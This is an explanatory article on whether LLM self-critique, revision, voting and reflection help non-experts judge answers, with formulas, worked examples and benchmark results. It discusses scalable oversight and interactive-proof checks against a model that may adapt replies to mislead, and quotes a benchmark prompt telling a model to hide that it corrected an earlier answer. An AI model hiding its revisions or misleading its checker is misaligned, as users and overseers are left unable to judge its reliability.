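# When model self-critique helps people who cannot judge the answer themselves

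## Self-critique, voting and reflection, and what a non-expert needs from them

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may get its first answer wrong. Researchers have developed several ways to make a model go over its work before anyone relies on it. In self-critique, the model points out faults in its own answer. In self-correction, it then revises the answer. Reflection is the broader term for a model reconsidering its work, either within one chain of reasoning or in a later turn of the conversation. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question many times without critiquing its answers, and the most common answer is chosen.

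Researchers usually test these methods on questions with an answer key, which people who take their own problems to a chatbot seldom have. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports a US poll in which 32% of adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that roughly 42% of the people who had asked AI about their physical health did not then consult a doctor or anyone else in health care. Artificial Lawyer's *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their Legal Needs* (2026) describes a survey for the British legal charity Justice in which 26% of 18- to 24-year-olds had turned to AI with a legal problem. Users commonly asked it to check what their lawyer had told them.

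In an invented but ordinary case, a woman who takes lithium for bipolar disorder has hurt her knee, and on a Sunday evening she asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a few days. The right answer is "not without asking your doctor or pharmacist first", because ibuprofen can make the kidneys remove lithium more slowly, so that it builds up to a harmful level. She does not know this, and the model's first draft is "yes, at the normal dose, with food to protect your stomach".

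### What each method does with her question

Critique-and-revise works on that draft. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which one model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and revises it. For the feedback step, the model receives the question and the draft, and is told to name a concrete change and the phrase that needs it. Here the feedback might be, "The answer deals with the stomach but not with lithium; add the effect on the kidneys." The model then receives the question, the draft and the feedback, and writes a new version. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds (four at most in the paper's tests) or when the feedback includes a signal that the answer is good enough, and the user gets the last version.

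Self-critique procedures vary. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026), the model repeatedly reviews its reasoning for medical accuracy and sound logic. If it never reports that it is satisfied within the permitted number of rounds, the researchers also take a majority vote over all the answers it gave. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, have the model answer and then revise for some tasks, and add a separate written critique between those steps for others. "Intrinsic" in their title means that the model revises without outside feedback from search results, running code, another model, a person or an answer key.

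One of their prompts tells the model not to apologise or mention that it is correcting a mistake when it writes the final answer. That makes sense in a benchmark, where only the final answer counts, but it matters a good deal for the woman with the sore knee. If a chatbot worked this way, she would read one confident paragraph without knowing that the previous draft had given the opposite answer.

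Reflection inside a reasoning chain happens earlier, before any reply reaches her. Reasoning models write a long working-out first, and a candidate answer usually appears somewhere in it, such as "so ibuprofen should be fine". The model may then add "Wait, lithium leaves the body through the kidneys" and change its answer, or it may repeat its earlier reasoning and keep the same answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counts everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. It labels a stretch of reflection confirmatory if the answer stays the same and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. A right answer can also become wrong. *FoE* (2026) counts only the passages where the model openly checks or doubts its work. The two definitions will give different counts for the same text, so it helps to know which one a study uses.

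Models can learn to reflect this way without being asked. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training an early version of its reasoning model with rewards only for correct final answers and correct formatting. The model began to stop and re-examine its steps without any examples of how to do it, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in its reasoning. A reflection that confirms the answer looks like diligence to a reader. If the woman opens the chain of reasoning and finds "let me double-check... yes, ibuprofen is fine", she will probably feel reassured, even though the check may have been useless.

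Self-consistency has the model answer the same question many times and returns the most common final answer, with no critique at any stage. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used 40 runs in its main tests. The reasoning differs between runs because each involves some randomness, but only the final answers are counted. If 26 of 40 runs on her question end in "ask first" and 14 in "yes", she gets "ask first". Wang and colleagues hypothesized that the many correct ways to think through a problem lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. This fails when most of the runs make the same mistake.

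Voting also requires answers that a program can count, such as "yes" or "ask first." If she had asked for a letter to her doctor explaining the problem, no two letters would match, and someone would first have to define when two letters agree.

These methods began with different purposes. Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in March 2022 to get more right answers out of models on arithmetic and commonsense questions. In June 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI published *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, which aimed to produce critiques that would help human evaluators notice flaws they would otherwise miss. Self-Refine, a form of critique-and-revise prompting, followed in March 2023 as a way to improve a model's output without extra training or human help.

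### Three different gains

The simplest benefit the woman could get is a more accurate answer with no extra effort. She asks once and reads one reply, without having to choose between answers or know that the model did extra work. Delivered accuracy measures this benefit. It is how often the single answer that reaches the user is right.

Suppose a method raises delivered accuracy on questions like hers from 70 in 100 to 80. That improvement is worth having, but 20 replies in 100 are still wrong, and she can't tell them from the other 80. She could also use a signal that tells her when to trust a reply. Wang and colleagues proposed using the share of samples that agree with the winning answer, with a low share as a warning that the model is unsure. A critique that reports "no errors found" is another candidate. Either signal is useful only if it appears more often with right answers than with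 wrong ones. The next section calculates how much more often it needs to appear.

A signal about whether an answer is reliable can help a non-expert even when it doesn't improve the answer. For example, a vote of 21 to 19 between two answers is useful if it leads her to call a pharmacist, whichever answer won.

She might also gain a critique that lets her judge for herself. Saunders and colleagues based their work on the assumption that checking a criticism is easier than finding the fault unaided. For instance, it takes less skill to confirm a bug in a program once someone has pointed to the line. In one of their examples, a model summarises the setting of a short story about an unusually hard-working king and places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, which any reader can confirm from the story's last words, "Minecraft Steve".

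Some critiques are harder to check than others. The woman can follow "Look for ibuprofen in the leaflet that came with your lithium" in two minutes. "The draft neglects reduced renal clearance" may be just as true, but she would have to take it on trust, which leaves her with only a second opinion from the source she was already unsure about. Saunders and colleagues treat judging whether a critique is valid and helpful as a separate task from writing one, and this user would have to do that judging herself.

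A study can easily show one of these gains without the others. Scoring revised answers against a key measures delivered accuracy, but it cannot show whether the critiques would help a person, because nobody in such a study reads them. An experiment that gives people the critiques may find that they catch more faults, even if the model makes no good use of the same critiques when it revises. And low agreement among samples could be an excellent warning that an answer may be wrong, even on questions where voting changes hardly any answers.

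Preference is another measure, and it is easy to mistake for accuracy. For tasks such as dialogue replies and made-up acronyms, Madaan and colleagues had people choose between the original and the refined output without knowing which was which. That is a fair way to test an acronym, but for the lithium question, a vote among people who know as little as the woman does would mostly show which reply reads better.

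### Results that need a knowledgeable chooser

Some of the most striking figures in this field do not measure self-critique, voting or reflection. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a model attempts the same problem up to thousands of times, and splits success into coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right (many papers call it pass@k, where k is the number of attempts). Precision, as the paper uses the term, is how often one can pick out the right attempts from all those made.

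If the chatbot answers the woman's question ten times, it might reply "yes, with food" seven times and "ask first" three times. The question then counts as solved under coverage, because the set contains a right answer, but the vote returns "yes, with food", which is wrong. A pharmacist reading all ten replies would spot a good one at once, but if the woman had a pharmacist with her, she wouldn't need the chatbot. She can see only that the replies split seven to three, so the coverage figure doesn't help her. The split might put her on her guard, and a study would have to measure that benefit as a warning.

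Researchers often compute coverage by assuming an oracle that always recognises the right answer, which gives an upper bound on what any real chooser could achieve. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) subtracts from this bound the success rate of the answers a system actually picks. The difference, the selection gap, measures how often the model produced a right answer but the system failed to pick it. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) write that "selection measures what ships", whereas coverage measures what a model could reach with a checker it will not have.

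More attempts do not by themselves help a non-expert choose the right one. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a simple case in which a hidden fact determines which of several actions is right. A model that does not know the fact will still find the right action if it tries often enough, but a chooser who also does not know it has no reason to prefer that action to the others, however many attempts there are. Choosing correctly requires new information from a source such as running the code, checking a proof by machine, or asking a reviewer who knows something relevant.

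In some fields, software can check the answers. It can run tests on a program or go through a formal proof line by line, so if at least one of a model's attempts is correct, the software can pick it out without an expert. No such check exists for a reply about lithium and ibuprofen.

Studies of self-correction can also rely on a chooser that already knows the right answer, though this is harder to spot. Stav and colleagues note that some of the improvements reported in earlier work depended on the answer key. If the system uses the key to revise only its wrong answers, revision can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. In ordinary use, a chatbot has no answer key.

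### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert here is someone who cannot determine, with the knowledge and time they have, whether the answer to a particular question is right. The woman in the example might be a tax lawyer and still be a non-expert on her question, as a cardiologist is when reading the break clause in a lease.

Researchers in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where they may outperform their supervisors, use "non-expert" in a similar way. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe non-expert participants as well-meaning people who understand the task but lack some crucial skill or knowledge, so they cannot reliably do the task or oversee a model doing it without help. One of their two tasks used specialised exam questions. The other used short stories of about 5,000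 words that any educated reader could follow in 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes, so the time limit alone made them non-experts. In each task, the researchers excluded the data of one of the five participants, who did so well without help that they probably had the knowledge participants were meant to lack.

Limited attention, like limited time, can leave people unable to judge an answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) deals with people who have a model build software from a plain description. It counts users as non-experts if limited attention or limited knowledge of software keeps them from reliably checking the result. These users also cannot fully specify what they want, so even a perfect check against their instructions might miss what they meant.

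Even professional mathematicians can be unable to judge an answer themselves. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on 700 problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them marked as open. An automatic checker filtered the responses, and a team of mathematicians reviewed the rest. Most of them were not experts in the relevant area, and they worked quickly, accepting noisier judgments, so that a smaller group of specialists would have few enough responses to examine carefully. Although the non-specialists knew far more mathematics than almost any chatbot user, they still could not have made the final judgment on many of those problems.

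Because the definition of a non-expert depends on the time and knowledge at hand, a person can stop being one in the middle of a task. A good critique brings this about by replacing "is this medical advice sound?" with a question the woman can answer, "does this leaflet mention ibuprofen?"

### Whose critique it is

So far, the model critiquing the answer has been the same one that wrote it. Many experiments with human participants use different models for the two roles, which affects what their findings mean for someone who asks a chatbot "are you sure?" about its own answer.

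When a model criticises its own answer, it can draw only on what it already had. That can be enough if the model learned about lithium and the kidneys but didn't use that knowledge in the draft. If the model never learned the link between the two drugs, the draft and the critique will both omit it. A separate model may catch the omission because it was trained differently or is more capable. Stav and colleagues accordingly class feedback from another model as external, along with search results and human comments.

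Even the 2022 work on "self-critiquing" models combines self-critique with critique of others' work. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model both to answer and to criticise, so that the critic would have any information the answerer had about its mistakes. But the people in their experiment also received the model's critiques of summaries written by humans, who had made some of the summaries misleading on purpose. A finding that critiques help people therefore applies to a chatbot reviewing its own answer only to the extent that the chatbot would detect the same faults in its own writing.

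## Calculating when a second pass, a vote or a clean review should raise trust

Suppose the woman with the sore knee learns that the chatbot revised its reply, took a vote on it, or reviewed it and found nothing wrong. A few error rates determine how much more she should trust the reply than the first draft, and the calculation is short.

### Revising once

A hypothetical model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and then revises all 100. Revision can change the score only by repairing wrong answers or spoiling right ones. If the model repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones, 9 wrong answers become right and 7 right answers become wrong, so the score rises to 72.

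Suppose the same model starts with 90 right answers on an easier set. At the same rates, it spoils 9 of them and repairs 3 mistakes, so its score falls to 84. The model revises as well as before, but it has fewer mistakes to repair and more right answers to spoil.

With A for the starting accuracy, w for the repair rate among wrong answers and c for the spoiling rate among right ones:

new accuracy = A(1 − c) + (1 − A)w

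Revision helps when it fixes more answers than it spoils. If A is the share of answers that were right at first, w the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and c the share of right answers that it spoils, this happens when (1 − A)w > Ac, or equivalently when A < w/(w + c). With w = 0.30 and c = 0.10, the break-even point is 75%, so revision improved the first set, which started below that level, and worsened the second, which started above it.

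Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives an equivalent condition that the repair rate must exceed the spoiling rate multiplied by A/(1 − A). That multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, then, a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers will become less accurate even if it repairs every mistake. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that this matters most for reasoning models, because they already get most questions right.

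The formula assumes nothing about how models work, and it holds for any set of questions on which someone has marked the answers before and after revision. The two rates can't be worked out from the totals alone. Reitich uses a result that Jie Huang and colleagues published in 2024, in which GPT-4's score on 200 school maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after revision. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with. The totals would be the same whether the model corrected none of them and spoiled eight right answers, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17.

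### Revising again and again

If one revision takes the made-up model from 70 to 72, ten might seem likely to take it a good deal further. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what happens if the two rates stay the same in every round. Applying the formula repeatedly gives

accuracy after t rounds = L − (1 − w − c)^t × (L − A), where L = w/(w + c)

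L is again the break-even point. Accuracy moves towards it from either side, so after enough rounds it makes no difference how good the first answer was. With the made-up rates, L is 75% and each round leaves 60% of the remaining distance. Accuracy that starts at 70% rises to 72%, 73.2% and 73.9%, but never passes 75%. Accuracy that starts at 90% falls to 84%, 80.4% and 78.2%.

If an answer key keeps the system from revising right answers, c is zero and L is 100%. The same model with the same repair rate then rises from 70% to 95% in five rounds, compared with just under 75% without the key.

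Yang and colleagues' curve closely fit the results of five rounds of actual revision on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. Those models are now several generations old, and the revision method was mild, since each round simply asked the question again. The assumption of a constant repair rate is less secure. Suppose 10 of the 30 wrong answers are slips the model can correct on a second look, while the other 20 come from facts it never learned. The first round repairs a third of the errors and the second repairs none. Extending the curve from the first round alone would predict far too much improvement in later rounds.

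### Voting when errors are independent, and when they aren't

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose three voters choose between "yes" and "ask first", each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on AI trading signals, gives the general formula for three voters, 3p² − 2p³, where p is each voter's accuracy. With fifteen such voters the majority is right 95% of the time, and with enough of them it is almost always right.

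The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time and one of fifteen is right 21% of the time.

Real voters often make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between one voter's being right and another's: 0 if they err independently, 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The share of right votes still averages p, but it swings more widely from question to question. To find its variance, add up N individual variances of p(1 − p) and N(N − 1) pairwise terms of ρp(1 − p), then divide by N². Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, give the result:

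variance of the vote share = p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

If fifteen independent voters are each right 70% of the time, the share of correct votes has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so it seldom drops below one half. If the correlation between voters is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 33 points and the majority is often wrong. Dividing the number of voters, N, by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation, gives the number of independent voters that would produce the same variance. Here that is 15/8, or about two. Adding voters barely helps, because this number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is two in this case. It measures how much information the vote share carries, but doesn't directly show how often the majority will be right.

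*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time. The panel was right on 90.9% of the questions on which all nine agreed, but nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

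### Voting by one model with itself

The correlation formula does not apply directly to self-consistency, where the voters are repeated runs of one model. Bay and Yearick compared separate sessions of a small model on the same 500 maths problems and found almost no correlation between runs once the question was fixed (about 0.0007). Runs look correlated across a whole benchmark because some questions are hard for all of them. On any single question, they behave like independent tosses of one biased coin, which may favour a wrong answer.

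Suppose that on the lithium question each run has a 40% chance of giving the right answer, a 45% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, and a 15% chance of giving one of many other answers. A vote over 100 runs is then right only about 29% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 about 4%. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the general rule for a right answer competing with one wrong answer. As the number of runs grows, the chance that the right answer gets more votes approaches 1 if it is more likely than the wrong one on a single run, 0 if it is less likely, and one half if the two are equally likely.

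On the same question, at least one of ten runs gets the right answer 99.4% of the time, since the chance that all ten miss it is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Adding more runs raises this coverage but makes the vote less accurate.

When there are many possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If it comes up 35% of the time and five different wrong answers come up 13% each, a large vote will nearly always find it. Wang and colleagues relied on mistakes scattering like this, but mistakes don't always scatter. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found in all ten comparisons he ran that switching on a model's reasoning mode made two wrong answers more likely to match. How often votes go wrong on real benchmarks has to be measured, as several papers have done, including *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026).

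A lopsided vote shows that the model gives one answer much more often than others, but not whether that answer is right. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls plurality voting a "mode amplifier" because it makes the model's most common answer more certain to win, even if that answer is wrong. To estimate the probability that an answer is right when 36 of 40 runs agree, someone has to test the model on many questions with known answers and count how often it is right at that level of agreement.

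### What a clean review is worth

Now suppose the model reviews its answer and reports no errors. Self-reviews can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Their catch rate is the share of wrong answers they reject, and their false-alarm rate is the share of right answers they reject.

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 60 are right. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of right answers passes 57 of them. If it catches 36% of the 40 wrong answers, it passes the other 64%, an average of 25.6. Of the 82.6 answers that pass, 57 are right, or 69%. A clean review therefore raises trust in an answer from 60% to 69%, which is hardly enough to act on. If the checker catches 90% of wrong answers, only 4 of them pass, and 57 of the 61 answers that pass are right, or 93%.

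This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

trust after a clean review = A(1 − false-alarm rate) / [A(1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − A)(1 − catch rate)]

Starting accuracy matters as much as the checker. On hard questions where only 10 answers in 100 are right, the better checker passes 9.5 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so an answer with a clean review has about a 51% chance of being right. The table uses the same invented rates throughout, including a 5% false-alarm rate.

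| Right before the review | Clean review, 36% catch rate | Clean review, 90% catch rate | Objection, 36% catch rate | Objection, 90% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 51% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 69% | 93% | 17% | 8% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% | 56% | 33% |

The columns for objections show that a checker that rarely objects and misses many errors is most useful when it does object. At 60% starting accuracy, the weak checker's approval raises trust by nine points, while its objection lowers trust to 17%. At 90% starting accuracy, however, an answer that the weak checker rejects is still more likely right than wrong. A model that rewrote every answer it doubted would then mostly be rewriting correct ones, which is how revision can lower a high score.

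The same rule works for any sign of reliability, including a lopsided vote. The new odds that an answer is right equal the starting odds (7 to 3 for 70% trust) multiplied by a ratio, which is how many times as often the sign appears with right answers as with wrong ones. Raising trust from 70% to 90% takes a ratio of about four, and raising it to 95% takes about eight. A clean review from a checker that wrongly flags 5% of right answers reaches a ratio of eight only if the checker catches about 88% of wrong answers.

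Repeating the review helps less than people might expect. Three clean results in a row from the weak checker would raise trust from 60% to 83% if its reviews erred independently, but the second and third add nothing if all three overlook the same missing fact.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports counts that allow the same calculation with real answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions while Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged it. Here, a clean review means that Haiku accepted an answer Sonnet never changed. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 151 of 198 first answers were right, or 76%. Haiku accepted 101 of those and only 7 of the 47 wrong ones, so 101 of the 108 answers with clean reviews were right, or 94%. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 96 of 513 first answers were right, or 19%. Haiku accepted 24 of those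 and 134 wrong ones, so 24 of the 158 answers with clean reviews were right, or 15%. The drop from 19% could be chance, but Haiku's approval was no reason to trust these answers more.

### Checking an answer one step at a time

The person could do some of the checking herself, in pieces small enough to manage, instead of only reading a verdict. The theory for this comes from interactive proofs in computer science, where a powerful prover makes a claim and a much weaker verifier tests it with questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026) sets out the basic bound. If a false claim passes each round with probability at most q, it passes all T rounds with probability at most q^T. At q = 0.5, at most about 3% of false claims pass five rounds.

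That version takes it for granted that the verifier makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption and give the person two separate ways to be fooled. The check may pass a false claim even when she carries it out perfectly, with probability at most q. Or she may carry it out wrongly. Let h be the lowest probability that she does it right. She is sure to reject a false claim only when she does the check properly and the check exposes the fault, which happens with probability at least h(1 − q). In the worst case every botched check ends in a pass, so a false claim gets through one round with probability at most

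1 − h(1 − q)

The product of this figure over all the rounds is an upper limit on the probability that she accepts a false claim. She accepts a true claim if, in every round, the model supplies what the check needs (with probability at least g) and she does the check correctly (with probability h). The probability that she accepts a true claim is therefore at least the product of g × h over all the rounds. Adding a check makes her less likely to accept a false claim, but it can also lead her to reject a true one.

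A small difference in how reliably she does each check can decide whether the procedure is useful. Suppose q = 0.5, the model always supplies what she needs, and she gets 90% of checks right. She then needs six checks to keep false acceptances below 5%, and the theory guarantees only that she accepts at least 53% of true claims. If she gets 99% of checks right, she needs five checks and accepts at least 95% of true claims.

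The result holds even if the rounds aren't independent and the model adapts its replies to mislead her, as long as a false claim has a known chance of failing each check whatever the model replies. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who wants to know whether a timetable has clashes. She lists every requirement, draws one at random, and compares the entries with the original records. If one of 100 requirements is violated, she has a 1 in 100 chance of drawing it. If she does 90% of comparisons correctly, she would need 332 passed checks in a row to bring the risk of accepting a bad timetable below 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once, without mistakes, would show for certain whether any was violated.

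Small checks do better when each has a good chance of exposing an error. To test a claimed product of two matrices (large tables of numbers), a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random string of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. In a worked case with assumed human error rates, five such tests keep false acceptances to 3.3% and accept at least 91% of true products. Redoing the whole multiplication is exact in principle, but the assumed chance of a slip is 6.2%, above the 5% target. The advantage of the small tests depends on these assumptions, since the full multiplication also meets the target when Zhang and colleagues halve its assumed mental load.

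Nobody has a complete list of requirements for the lithium question. The woman can ask the chatbot "what about my kidneys?" and get a fluent reply, but in this theory that counts as clarification and adds no evidence, because nobody knows how likely a wrong answer is to fail that test. Looking up ibuprofen in the leaflet is closer to a real check, but she would still have to guess how likely the leaflet is to expose this particular mistake.

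A low false-acceptance rate doesn't by itself justify high trust. Suppose a procedure accepts 5% of false claims and 80% of true ones, and only 10% of the claims it checks are true. By Bayes' rule, an accepted claim then has a 64% chance of being true.

### Where the rates come from

All these formulas need error rates as inputs. To measure repair, spoiling, catch and false-alarm rates, somebody has to know which answers were right. The woman can't work out the rates from her own conversations, however many she has, because she can't tell which replies were wrong.

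She could borrow rates from a published test, but they may not fit her case. Reitich had two small models each solve 500 arithmetic problems with the other's worked solution in view. Mistral's accuracy rose from 35% to 85% when it saw Llama 3.2's solutions, while Llama's fell from 84% to 67% when it saw Mistral's. The mix of questions also matters. On fresh problems with the same mix of difficulty, rates averaged over all levels predicted Mistral's new accuracy to within about 1 percentage point. When Reitich reweighted the problems towards a single difficulty level, the average error grew to about 7 points. Using separate rates for each level roughly halved that error, but a chatbot user isn't told how hard her question is for the model.

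The rate for human checking is the least certain. Zhang and colleagues need it to hold for every check at every point in the conversation, even when a model gives accurate replies laid out in a way that makes them hard to check. An average success rate from a group of volunteers wouldn't establish that. The values in Zhang and colleagues' examples are illustrative, and they say that whether people can do such checks reliably is untested.

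## Benchmark tests of models revising their own answers

The repair and spoiling rates in these formulas come mostly from one kind of experiment. Researchers have a model answer each question in a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The model then revises each answer without outside help, sometimes after writing a critique of it, and the researchers mark both versions against the key.

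### Early gains that depended on the answer key

Several papers in 2023 reported that models reasoned better after revising their work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated two of the methods in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found that the gains came from the rule for when to stop. The earlier experiments had checked each answer against the answer key and stopped revising as soon as it was right, so the models could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

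Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Random guessing after each wrong first answer would have raised the score to about 88%, because each question has five options and two different guesses among the remaining four have an even chance of including the right one.

Huang and colleagues then removed the answer key and let the model decide whether to keep its answer. GPT-3.5's score on the same test fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in this test often look relevant to the question, and the request for a review seems to have pushed the model towards them. The losses were smaller on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds. GPT-4's drop from 191 right answers to 183, mentioned earlier, was also on GSM8K, and a second round lowered the count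 to 178. The researchers tried three wordings of the critique request on two other models, and none raised either model's score.

Huang and colleagues found that a poor first prompt can make revision look more effective than it is. One Self-Refine task was to write text using a given list of concepts, and the feedback prompt explained the requirements more fully than the first prompt. When they reran this task, revision raised the score from 53% to 61%. With a clearer first prompt, the model's answers scored 82% without revision, and revising them lowered the score to 75%.

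Revision also takes extra computation, which a system could use in other ways. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's solutions for two rounds, producing nine responses per question, they got 83% of GSM8K right. A majority vote over nine separate answers got 88%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and found that many papers used unrealistic or unfair tests. They called a test unrealistic if it used the answer key, and unfair if the reviser had information or instructions that could have improved the first answer. Setting such tests aside, they found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself improved its answers on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to the method, such as questions whose answer is a list, where the model can check each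 item separately. Revision did work when the model had reliable outside feedback, or when developers had trained it to revise, using large amounts of data. They concluded that the main obstacle was producing a good critique.

### Tasks on which revision now helps

Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. In June 2026, Stav and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Large, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model on six benchmarks. The Pro model was Gemini 3 Pro on some benchmarks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on others, because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro partway through. On logic puzzles and three word games, each model answered and then revised its answer. On BBEH, a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning task, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it wrote a separate critique before revising. Revision raised the five models' average score on every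 benchmark.

The result was clearest on the logic puzzles, where revision removed about 66% of the errors on average and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the model has to label every letter true or false so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the list.

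The results on the other two benchmarks were more mixed. The middle columns of this table give percentages of all questions, as Stav and colleagues report them.

| Test and model | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Logic puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 12.75% | 13.25% | 34.5% |
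| BBEH multiple choice, Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 4% | 2.9% | 85.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 11% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 10.56% | 9.32% | 35.4% |

Counting spoiled answers as a percentage of all questions understates the damage. Claude Haiku initially got only 35% of the BBEH multiple-choice questions right, so when it changed right answers to wrong ones on 13.25% of all questions, it lost 38% of its right answers. On Humanity's Last Exam it lost 77% of them, but its overall score still rose because it had so many wrong answers to correct.

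Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 1.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which could easily be chance. Out of 161 answers, it repaired 17 (16% of its wrong ones) and spoiled 15 (27% of its right ones). At those rates, the break-even starting accuracy from the previous section is 37%, and the model started at 34%.

To see what distinguishes the tasks where revision helps, Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate the 23 kinds of BBEH task for how easy an answer is to verify and how much reasoning it takes. The average gain from revision correlated with both ease of verification (0.65) and the amount of reasoning required (0.54). Revision raised scores by 16 points on puzzles that ask which person lives in which house and lowered them by 4 points on film recommendations, which require little reasoning and leave little to check.

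These correlations use gains averaged over five models, and averaging tends to make correlations stronger. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the strongest model in the test, the correlation between gain and ease of verification was only 0.13. The study didn't compare revision with voting or other ways of using the extra computation, so it can't show that revision was the best use of that computation.

A non-expert least needs the model's self-critique on problems like the logic puzzles, since a short program could check the solution. The lithium question depends on a fact about the kidneys, so it is more like the exam questions, where revision introduced nearly as many wrong answers as it corrected.

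Revision can also hurt performance when a model changes its answers too readily. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku's score fell when it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, while Gemini 3 Pro's score rose when it changed its clue in 38% of turns.

### Large gains from poor first answers

The biggest improvements in this literature should be read cautiously, because they often start from surprisingly low scores. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tested 29 models with downloadable weights on three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, improved by 25.5 points on GSM8K from a starting score of only 17.4%, correcting 381 answers and spoiling 44. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the same model got about 82% of GSM8K right at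 the first attempt. Much of the gain was therefore probably recovery from a bad first prompt, or from a limit on answer length, as in the Self-Refine task that Huang and colleagues reran.

Tie and colleagues' benchmark has a similar problem. They compared eleven correction methods on seven sets of questions, and report that Self-Refine raised average accuracy on GPQA, the difficult science test, from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would average 25%. A starting score below that suggests that the first prompt worked poorly or that the marking missed some correct answers.

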